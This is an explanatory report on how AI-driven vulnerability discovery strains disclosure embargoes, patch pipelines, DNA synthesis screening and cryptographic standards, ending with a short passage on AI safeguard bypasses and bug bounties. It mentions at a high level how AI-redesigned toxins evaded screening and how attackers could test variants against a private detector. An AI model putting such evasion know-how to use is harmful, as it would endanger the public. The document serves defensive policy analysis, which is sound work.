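His other observation is more worrying for embargoes. He found that his own agents could discover the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*), so he could have been using it well before the public patch. As a maintainer, he may have understood the hint better than a stranger would, but hints also seem to have helped Claude Mythos 5 in the test on known logic bugs.

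This means the rate $r$ depends on what people have heard as well as on the flaw itself. Suppose a flaw has a 20 percent yearly chance of rediscovery, and after 60 days someone mentions the affected feature in a public chat. The chance that anyone else has found it by then is under 4 percent. If the hint gives searchers a 50 percent chance of finding it each day, the total chance reaches 97 percent five days later. For a flaw like this, preventing the leak reduces the risk far more than shortening the planned window by a few weeks.

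During an embargo, even a vague warning to a customer or an oddly urgent meeting about one component could be enough of a hint.

### The number nobody publishes

Anthropic cited rising rediscovery as a reason for its shorter deadlines but gave no figure. The claim is credible because the company handles many reports and would hear when someone else had already found the same weakness. But if the share of weaknesses rediscovered within 90 days rose only from 2 percent to 4 percent, that would hardly justify a new deadline, while a rise to 60 percent would make even 30 days seem long.

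In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that several flaws on Anthropic's public list of findings had been patched before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers or another researcher may have found these flaws independently. AISLE, for instance, had found one OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

Garrity also estimated that, at the pace of its first two months, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its backlog of roughly 23,000 possible vulnerabilities. He thought others would find many of them in the meantime. At RAND's rediscovery rate, others would find about 13 percent of the real flaws in that time, and at 20 percent a year they would find about 41 percent. If the median time to rediscovery were 60 days, they would find practically all of them. The backlog is therefore mainly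 dangerous if someone steals it, unless rediscovery is so fast that attackers will soon have the flaws anyway.

Case reports can't show how often flaws are rediscovered because they don't include the total number of flaws found. A flaw found twice makes news, as with EDK II or the PHP flaw that two teams reported on the same day, but a flaw that only one person found usually doesn't. This makes rediscovery look more common than it is. Attackers' secret discoveries rarely appear in any count, which makes it look less common.

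The most useful estimate of the rediscovery rate would come from a complete set of privately reported flaws, including those that nobody found again. For each flaw, the organisation would record how many days it stayed secret and whether someone else independently reported it during that time. Dividing the number of rediscoveries by the total days of secrecy estimates the daily rate. If 400 flaws stayed secret for a total of 20,000 days and others rediscovered 100 of them, the rate would be 0.005 a day, or a 14 percent chance of rediscovery within 30 days and a 36 percent chance within 90.

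One average would still not show the difference between easy and hard flaws, so the organisation should give separate figures for different kinds of software and for rediscoveries in the first week, month and quarter. It should also say whether the second finder used the same model or received a hint. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could publish all of this without identifying any unrepaired flaw.

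The count would still leave out attackers. Defenders could get some idea of the attackers' share by checking each newly detected zero-day attack against the flaws they already knew about. A match would show that the flaw had not stayed secret, but attackers who were never caught would still not be counted.

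## Whether defenders can fix weaknesses faster than attackers use them

An attacker who rediscovers a flaw gains nothing against a computer that already has the patch. The danger to its owner depends on the period of exposure, which runs from the first day an attacker can use the flaw until the owner installs the patch. Counting days from the private report, if an attacker is ready on day $A$ and the owner installs the patch on day $I$, the period of exposure is

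$$E = I - A$$

or zero if the owner installs the patch first. A flaw can stay secret for 90 days without exposing anyone, and it can also become public along with a good patch and still expose millions of people who don't update.

To protect a computer from a flaw, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, write a patch, release the patch and install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster. An agent can also build a test case to confirm a flaw and can draft a patch for a few dollars. AI has helped much less with release and installation, which depend on testing, schedules and someone being willing to restart the machine.

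Speeding up one step of the repair process does not always shorten the time a company is exposed. Suppose a patch comes out on day 30, an attacker takes two days to work out the flaw from it, and a company takes 30 days to install it. The company is exposed for 28 days, from day 32 to day 60. If an agent helps the maintainer release the patch on day 10, the attacker is ready on day 12 and the company is safe on day 40, which is still 28 days of exposure. The earlier patch helps only against an attacker who can find the flaw without it. If an attacker were ready on day 5, the earlier patch would reduce the exposure from 55 days to 35.

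### From candidate to patch

The best public figures on the earlier steps come from Anthropic, which counts the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. According to the company's disclosure dashboard, the totals on 2 November 2026 were:

| Step | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
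| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review, 3,225 without it |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

The table shows two large drops. The first is at human review, where the outside firms have looked at only about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic describes this review as the step that limits how fast it can report. The second is between reply and repair, as maintainers have responded to most of the reports but fixed few of the flaws.

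Confirmed flaws can also wait to be reported. The firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports had been through their review. Duplicates and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix account for some of the difference. Anthropic says many other confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

The share has doubled in about five months, from 6 percent in May, when 97 of 1,596 reported findings had a patch. But the number of reported findings without a known patch tripled over the same period, from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic's total grew by six to seven reports for every new patch. The true ratio was probably a little higher, because in November the company stopped counting many reports that duplicated its other findings and some it had withdrawn (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

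### What the 12 percent leaves out

The patched share makes maintainers look slower than they are, mostly because many reports are too new for volunteers to have fixed the flaws. But new reports can't explain most of the gap between reports and patches. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 findings reported by May, 61 percent of those findings would still have had no known patch after five months. The real percentage must be higher if any patches were for later reports, unless many of the earlier findings were duplicates.

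Anthropic can also count only the patches it knows about. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and a fix within a larger change would be easy to miss. Some of the 3,225 reports without outside review will be mistaken and so will never lead to a patch. If they are wrong as often as the reviewed findings were, about 190 are mistaken, and excluding those would raise the patched share only from 12 to 13 percent. Maintainers also decide not to fix some real bugs, perhaps because the bugs affect code that hardly anyone can reach.

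In other ways, the 12 percent figure overstates defenders' progress. Anthropic counts a finding as patched when a patch "has landed" after the report, which could mean that the repair is in the public code but not yet in the version most people use. The company also warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. Users remain exposed until they install the patch, but Anthropic has no count of installations, and probably nobody could produce one for open-source code that other companies have copied into thousands of products.

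A more informative measure would be the share of all reports sent in one month that have a released patch after 30, 90 and 180 days. Reports with and without outside review should have separate figures, since a low share could result from incorrect reports as well as slow patching.

At first, outsiders had trouble checking even the basic record. In June, Garrity complained that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 27 fixed findings and had not changed in nearly three weeks. Part of the gap between those 27 and the 97 patches is deliberate, since Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure window closes. But ten findings were still hidden after their 90-day deadline had passed. The ledger gave CVE numbers for only 14 of the listed flaws, although all of them had one, and it omitted the FreeBSD flaw featured in Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing. It also gave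 severity ratings without the scores behind them, so nobody could work out why Claude tended to rate flaws too highly.

Anthropic has dealt with some of this. The November list includes the FreeBSD flaw and many more CVE records, and withdrawn entries stay visible so the company can't quietly remove its mistakes. But the list still gives severity only as a one-word rating, from critical to low.

### How good the AI-written patches are

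If repair is the slow part, agents could write the patches too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, from a new research team at the password manager company 1Password, tested how well this works in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws, including ones in Linux, the Chrome browser and the mail server Exim. All six had become public between March and May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the official patches in training. The team chose flaws whose repair involved several files, functions or paths through the code.

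The models worked under three conditions: a single attempt, repeated attempts with an automatic checker, and free exploration. Each flaw also had nine versions of the instructions, some of which gave the wrong cause or recommended the wrong repair. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination, for a total of 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official patch.

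Only 26 percent of the remaining patches fixed the flaw without causing other problems, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Another 20 percent fixed it but changed how the program behaved, such as by rejecting valid input as well as malicious input. The other 54 percent failed. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down that 54 percent: 49.3 percent left at least one way to exploit the flaw, 2.3 percent introduced a new security problem, and 2.2 percent did both.

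Accurate instructions raised the share of clean fixes to only 31 percent, while wrong information lowered it to 15 percent. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile because they blocked the known route to dangerous code but left the code in place, where another route could reach it.

This study is smaller than its thousands of patches suggest, because they cover only six flaws. The results show fairly precisely how two models did on those six, but they are a very small sample of the flaws in the world's software, and the success rate varied widely among them. They were also hard by design. The models did most of the grading, each checking its own patches and the other's, and people looked at the disagreements.

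Trail of Bits objected that some of the study's prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at their default settings instead of their highest reasoning effort. It found that 86 percent of the patches it examined blocked the exploit supplied with the task. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, repeats these criticisms but notes, as Trail of Bits did, that blocking one exploit is not a full repair. Both sides have some stake in the dispute, since Trail of Bits works on Patch the Planet and the 1Password paper criticises two of that programme's patches. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, also found arithmetic errors and limited discussion of earlier research in the study.

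A more basic gap is that the researchers didn't measure how often people get such repairs right. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* is hostile throughout, but it supports this point well by noting that in the two projects where the paper lets readers check a human repair, the first human repair was defective too. The 26 percent figure is a good reason not to release an agent's patch unchecked, but it doesn't show that maintainers would do better without one.

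*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 11 patching agents on 213 repairs in 32 real projects. The researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and changed the surrounding code so that agents could not simply repeat patches they remembered. The three best agents blocked the original exploit more than 97 percent of the time. Their success fell to between 75 and 82 percent when the researchers tried other inputs that could trigger the same flaw, and to roughly half when the program also had to keep working normally. On 67 of the 213 repairs, every agent failed.

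For example, one part of mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language, prepared some data wrongly, and another part crashed when it tried to read the data. An agent added a check where the crash happened. This stopped the reported crash, but the data was still wrong, and other parts of the program could still fail in the same way. A maintainer who tested the patch only with the reported exploit would have accepted it.

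Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was not at the point where the program crashed, so results should be better for ordinary repairs. Newer models have also come out since both studies. Even so, the results suggest that a drafted patch saves a maintainer less time than it seems to. The 1Password researchers argue that someone who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could often have written it. Anthropic partly agrees, saying in a response to the study quoted by 1Password that writing patches has outpaced verifying them. It recommended testing patches by running the program and having experts make the final decision.

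### Attacks on flaws that already have a patch

Attackers seem to be concentrating on the last step. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that the number of flaws made public each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, attackers used 141 of the newly disclosed flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025.

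That is a serious increase, but attackers still use very few of the flaws that become public. Even if every month had only matched January's total, the 141 would be less than 0.4 percent of the flaws made public. A company that can tell which flaws attackers are likely to use does not have to rush every patch. But this may be getting harder to tell. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws discovered by AI allow remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine from a distance.

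Google attributed the rise mainly to attacks on flaws that already had a patch, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI compare software versions and study patches than to look for new flaws. Defenders can shorten their exposure to these attacks only by installing patches faster, not by writing them faster.

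The finding may understate the danger from zero-days, because people are more likely to notice an attack on a flaw they know about. Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding it before the attack.

Large software makers can now release far more patches than they used to. In Epoch AI's count of serious CVE records from 21 large organisations, the June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Big companies usually publish these records when they have a patch, so the increase is evidence of faster repair as well as faster discovery. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its regular monthly release in July.

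Customers then have to install the patches. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. Few hospitals or local governments could do the same, so a small clinic can remain exposed for months to a bug that a large bank can patch in days.

### The outages of November 2026

Installing patches quickly can also break things. Between 12 and 17 November, failures disrupted Microsoft 365, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Senator Mark Warner saw good reason to think the disruptions were "the unintended consequences of efforts to make our systems safer" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

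There is good evidence that patching led to an outage at the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, did "not come back up" after organisations patched the October PHP flaws. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) reviewed nine outages from that week and found explicit reports of vulnerability patching only for the NSA outage.

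Several of the others had different causes. The FAA's trouble began when work on its network in Arkansas flooded an older system with traffic. At Workday, which runs payroll software, services at a backup site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases. The Microsoft and Apple cases are harder to classify because either could have involved a security patch. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started deploying over the summer, but did not immediately say what the fix was for. Apple mentioned only an internal update.

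Hochstein also notes reports that bank executives and the NSA told Congress the outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities. They know more about their own systems than outsiders do, but they have published little that others can check. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the research chief at Downdetector, which collects reports of outages, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend. So it would be wrong to attribute all of the week's outages to fixing flaws found by AI.

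More patches would still cause more outages even if nobody hurried. If each patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing down an important system, a company that installs 500 patches a year has a 39 percent chance of at least one such failure, and a company that installs 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. Testing each patch for longer reduces the risk of an outage but leaves systems vulnerable for longer. When attackers are already using a flaw, it usually makes sense to accept the risk of an outage and install the patch. For a minor flaw on a machine with no connection to the internet, a few weeks of testing adds little risk.

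### Two kinds of work for maintainers

Complaints about the large number of AI findings often combine two problems that need different remedies: false reports, which waste maintainers' time, and valid ones, which create work that needs doing.

Maintainers' accounts suggest that false reports are a heavy burden, since most of the reports sent to BIND and PowerDNS did not justify a CVE record. Trail of Bits describes "a firehose of security findings" in which already stretched maintainers must separate real flaws from convincing mistakes. As a partner in Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits has an interest in this description, but the description matches what the maintainers say.

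Valid reports take longer to deal with than false ones. Adapting dnsmasq's patches for old versions and changing the PHP engine would have been just as much work without any false reports.

Better reports can increase maintainers' total work because more of them lead to repairs. A hypothetical project might receive 50 reports that each take an hour to check, with each real flaw taking eight hours to repair. If 10 percent of the reports are valid, the maintainers spend 50 hours checking and 40 hours on repairs, for a total of 90 hours. If 94 percent are valid, as in Anthropic's reviewed findings, repairs take 376 hours and the total rises to 426. The maintainers fix 47 flaws instead of 5, but they spend nearly five times as many hours.

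Anthropic sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each, but some projects received more. The public records include a dozen or more for wolfSSL, an encryption library, and a dozen for FreeRDP, a program for controlling another computer remotely. Anthropic says it considers the severity of its findings and the volume of reports a project already has before contacting the maintainers. But the duplicates it removed in November had already gone to maintainers, some of whom presumably had to work out for themselves that two reports described the same bug.

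Linus Torvalds thinks the surge has peaked for the Linux kernel, but smaller projects may take longer to catch up because they have fewer paid developers.

### How many findings an agent should send

For most open-source software, the bottleneck is now repair, if that includes checking that a patch works and getting people to install it. Anthropic alone has more than 30,000 candidate flaws that no outside firm has reviewed and more than 4,000 reported findings with no known patch. Finding flaws faster would mostly add to these backlogs. Discovery may still be the bottleneck for a company that has plenty of engineers but has never searched its code with a good model, and for a neglected program that only attackers are examining.

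The number of findings an agent sends should therefore depend on how many the maintainers can fix. A volunteer who can repair one flaw a week will finish about four within Anthropic's new 30-day limit for serious flaws. If eight such reports arrive on the same day, about half will miss the deadline, and the finder must either publish unpatched flaws or ignore its own rule. Sending four now and four a month later avoids this, but the finder then has to protect a secret list of flaws. That is another reason to search more slowly or to pay people to help with the repairs.

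Maintainers need to know immediately if attackers are already using a flaw, or if it is severe and several cheap public models can also find it, even when many other reports are waiting. A minor flaw that only the best restricted model can find should go to the back of the queue.

While a project works through its backlog of flaws, agents can try to break proposed patches with many different inputs, check that the program still handles normal ones, and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. If the project already has eight serious flaws to repair, this help is probably worth more than finding another.

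## Weaknesses that a software update cannot repair

Research agents can find weaknesses that, unlike ordinary software flaws, cannot be fixed with a patch. A vaccine against a biological threat may take years to develop, if one is possible at all, and replacing a common form of encryption means changing a vast number of separate systems. In these cases, following the software custom of warning the maker and publishing a few months later could do serious damage.

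Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against copying computer security's disclosure custom into other fields. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics also drew on that field. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that malicious people could easily do the same. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that people who found software flaws often waited before disclosing them. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that such arguments rely on facts about software that may not hold elsewhere.

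### Four questions about a dangerous finding

In their account, disclosure usually works for software because patches are often easy to write, remove the flaw completely and reach many users automatically. Attackers could also have found many of the flaws themselves, so secrecy achieves less. That account now looks too optimistic for open-source projects with long repair backlogs, but software is still much easier to fix than most things.

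Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings around the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, although people in his own field, computer security, expected such findings to be published. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a design for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour protect itself.

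For any dangerous finding, these examples suggest asking whether a fix exists, who can apply it and how fast, and whether the finding helps defenders more than attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. Research agents could widen this zone by helping novices apply what they read, or narrow it by helping experts make the discovery without the paper. The narrowing may already be large in software, where rediscovery can take little effort. In biology, widening seems more likely, since confirming a discovery usually takes a laboratory.

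Researchers sometimes excuse a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every group could use it. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a good test if the field can agree on a rule, but a laboratory that follows it alone may still lose out to a less careful one.

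The two researchers tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Attacks that use AI often exploit social habits, which are hard to change. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and nobody can patch the habit of recognising people by their voices. The analysis was theoretical, though, and it deliberately left out the other benefits of publication, such as new medicines, which could make a finding worth publishing even if it harms security overall.

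### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Biological weaknesses often have no fix. For example, there is still no vaccine for some viruses, including HIV. But one of the main protections against misuse, the screening of DNA orders, relies on programs that their makers can update.

Microsoft researchers found that those screening programs may not recognise toxins redesigned with AI. Protein-design tools can propose a version of a toxin that has a very different sequence but might still work in a similar way. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz described the problem in an October 2023 technical report, which *The Paraphrase Project* lists as the study that framed the later work. The researchers then used an open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*.

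Before the repair, not all of the systems could reliably detect the redesigned sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that afterwards they detected an average of 97 percent of a subset that the researchers had selected using computational measures. GlobalSpec describes this subset as the most dangerous sequences. The 97 percent rate therefore does not cover all 75,000 variants, and individual systems may have detected less than the average.

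The remaining 3 percent could matter to someone who can try many variants, though it is unclear whether the proteins would work, because they were computer predictions. If each variant had an independent 3 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 did would be 46 percent. In practice, a DNA company would probably notice a customer whose orders kept raising alarms, but an attacker with a private copy of the screening software could test variants without alerting anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed the same problem with software that detects AI-written news, since a writer can use the detector to keep only the articles it misses. They saw this as a reason not to make such detectors freely available.

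Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explains in *When AI Meets Biology* that the team copied the way security researchers handle zero-days. It worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to test the weakness and develop patches. Wittmann and his colleagues waited until companies had widely adopted the patches before publishing the study in *Science* on 2 October 2025. A 90-day deadline would have expired long before the ten months ended. The longer wait seems right because the people who could fix the weakness were cooperating, and early publication would have given them little they didn't already have.

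The team still had to decide how much to publish. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce the study and build on it, while others wanted to hold back more. The compromise was tiered access run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

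IBBIS sorts the study's data and code into several tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers who request access must give their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running. Horvitz believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such an arrangement.

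Tiered access is much better than an informal promise to send the data to colleagues who ask. Critics of the study can check it, and the arrangement doesn't depend on one researcher answering emails for decades. Capable scientists without a recognised institution will still find it harder to get access, and a signed promise can't undo a leak. Tiered access also protects only what outsiders can't easily recreate. The team used an open-source design tool, so a future research agent might reconstruct much of the withheld work from the public summary, in which case the updated screening would matter more than the secrecy.

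The screening will need more updates as design tools improve. Integrated DNA Technologies, a DNA company that took part in the study, says that the industry must keep testing its software against new redesigned sequences. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert raises the harder problem of recognising a dangerous protein that nobody has seen before. Comparing orders with a list of known dangers can't do that, however often the list is updated.

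### Finding a weakness before anyone relies on it

The best time to find a weakness in a cryptographic method is before anyone adopts it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as protection against future quantum computers. Anthropic also reported a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very common encryption method. Neither result affected a system in use.

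The Hacker News (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview developed and checked the HAWK attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The two larger versions remained impractical to attack. CyberScoop explained that HAWK could regain its strength by doubling the size of its keys, but would then lose much of its appeal.

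Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and coordinated the announcement with them. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. Researchers had been free to try to break HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review. The designers could fix the problem by dropping the proposal, and no working system had to be replaced, so publishing the weakness gave attackers almost no help.

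The lattice results of 30 November concerned two methods that NIST had already made standards: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, the new quantum attack on structured lattices would need far more than $2^{1000}$ operations against the smallest versions of both.

The result is important because of how the number of steps in the attack grows. If an attack takes $2^n$ steps on a problem of size $n$, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. If it takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, the number rises only from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$. The real attack grows in the second way when one part of the problem gets larger and the number of parts stays fixed, although it takes vastly more steps than in this illustration. ML-KEM and ML-DSA gain strength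 by adding parts of size 256, so the discovery doesn't directly undermine how they scale.

The other results were reassuring. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice method, and some of its findings strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. NIST (2026) assessed the published research and said it "remains confident" in its standards, but Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

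The review group advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. It suggested combining methods that rely on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one method. It also asked AI companies to report which attacks they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent. Failed attacks are some of the safest results a company can publish, because they give an attacker little beyond a list of approaches to avoid. Defenders can also use them to see which methods have survived a serious search.

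### The discoveries nobody has published

Two days after the lattice papers, the US government revealed that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affect cryptography already in use. The NSA, the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency, said in a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA's own advisory that day described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information and called for immediately speeding up the switch to post-quantum methods (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat.

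Eight large technology companies backed the call to switch. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a mathematical cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

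Most organisations will take much longer. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the security researcher Steven Bellovin, shows how slowly cryptography changes. In 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA, a method from the 1970s, to elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses shorter keys. Many still had not moved ten years later, when the agency told them to save their money for the coming post-quantum methods. NIST released the first of those standards in 2024. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a presidential order in June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish the switch. The most important systems have to change how they agree on keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031, and some will need new hardware.

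Even a perfect replacement can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical. If a message must stay secret for $L$ years, the switch takes $M$ years, and a practical attack arrives in $Q$ years, then everything sent before the switch stays safe only if

$$L + M \le Q$$

Suppose an embassy needs 25 years of secrecy, takes five years to switch, and an attack arrives in ten years. Messages sent under the old system just before the switch is complete would need 25 years of protection but get only five. Even an immediate switch would not protect messages sent last year. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas he does not much care who can read his shopping history by then. Most people's data falls between the two, so they need a faster switch but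 have less reason to panic.

### Publishing or withholding when replacement takes years

Replacement takes years, and an attack published this month would be available to criminals the whole time. The case for withholding the method is therefore much stronger than for an ordinary software flaw. A warning without the method can still persuade people to begin the replacement.

Suppose replacement would take 60 months without any warning and 36 months with one. If the danger is otherwise the same each month, the warning helps as long as it raises the monthly danger by less than two-thirds. If full publication then cut the time from 36 months to 30, it would be the better choice only if it raised the monthly danger by less than another fifth. A usable attack on common encryption would surely raise it by more than that. Although these numbers are invented, full publication could be the better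 choice only if it sped up replacement enormously or most attackers already had the method.

The second condition could soon be met. Two companies separately found weaknesses, and a source in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, secrecy might keep a foreign government from making the same discovery for only a few months. That is enough time to protect some critical systems, but not to replace the internet's encryption.

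Officials can withhold the method of an attack and still say which algorithms are weak, and their silence about the weak algorithms has caused trouble. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the NSA's new advice with its older recommendations and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites use, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He maintains a widely used cryptography library, so engineers will take his view seriously. His inference is plausible but far from certain, because the NSA wrote the guidance mainly for national security systems, where those curves were already unapproved, and didn't say that anyone had broken them.

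After a briefing, Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. But the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure for systems that can't switch yet, which led Bellovin to suspect that AI had made no progress against RSA. An administrator who can replace only one system this month would choose differently depending on whom they believed.

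Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that this guesswork will lead to rushed upgrades that cost more and break important systems. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. NIST's statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the unpublished discoveries. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, since its work includes breaking other people's codes. The NSA's call for everyone to upgrade is some evidence that it does not want to preserve these weaknesses for spying, but it doesn't show when the agency first learned of them.

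The NSA is also considering controls on the research itself. According to the Reuters report, it may require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and expects foreign companies to continue the research anyway.

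A short pause while experts assess a serious discovery is reasonable, but a long one would also stop work that protects people. The search that exposed HAWK's weakness kept a weak method from becoming a standard, and the lattice work gave people more reason to trust some of the alternatives. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results if the government classified them. Anthropic and OpenAI also defend continued testing in their joint statement, arguing that cryptography earns trust by surviving repeated attacks.

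For the current discoveries, it would make sense to confirm which algorithms need replacing first and keep the attacks secret while critical systems switch. The drawback is that naming an algorithm would show other researchers where to direct their agents. But they can already infer much of this from the advisory and the public guesses about elliptic curves, while administrators still lack reliable information about which algorithms to replace. A group of independent cryptographers could check the findings under an embargo and say publicly how urgent they are, much as the review group did for the lattice results.

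### Safeguards in AI models

A flaw in an AI model's safeguards is hard to repair because there may be no particular line of code to correct. A model's refusals come from its training and depend on a huge number of parameters. A developer can train the model to refuse one disguised request and find that a slightly different version still works. Stricter training may also make it refuse harmless questions.

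In its 2024 rules for rewarding people who report security flaws, OpenAI offered up to $20,000 for ordinary vulnerabilities but excluded ways around a model's safeguards, which it said "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". People could report those through a separate form, without payment. OpenAI also promised legal protection for good-faith research on models and said it might reward some academic work. The distinction was sensible for deciding who should do the repair, but paying for only one kind of report gave outsiders less reason to look for safeguard failures.

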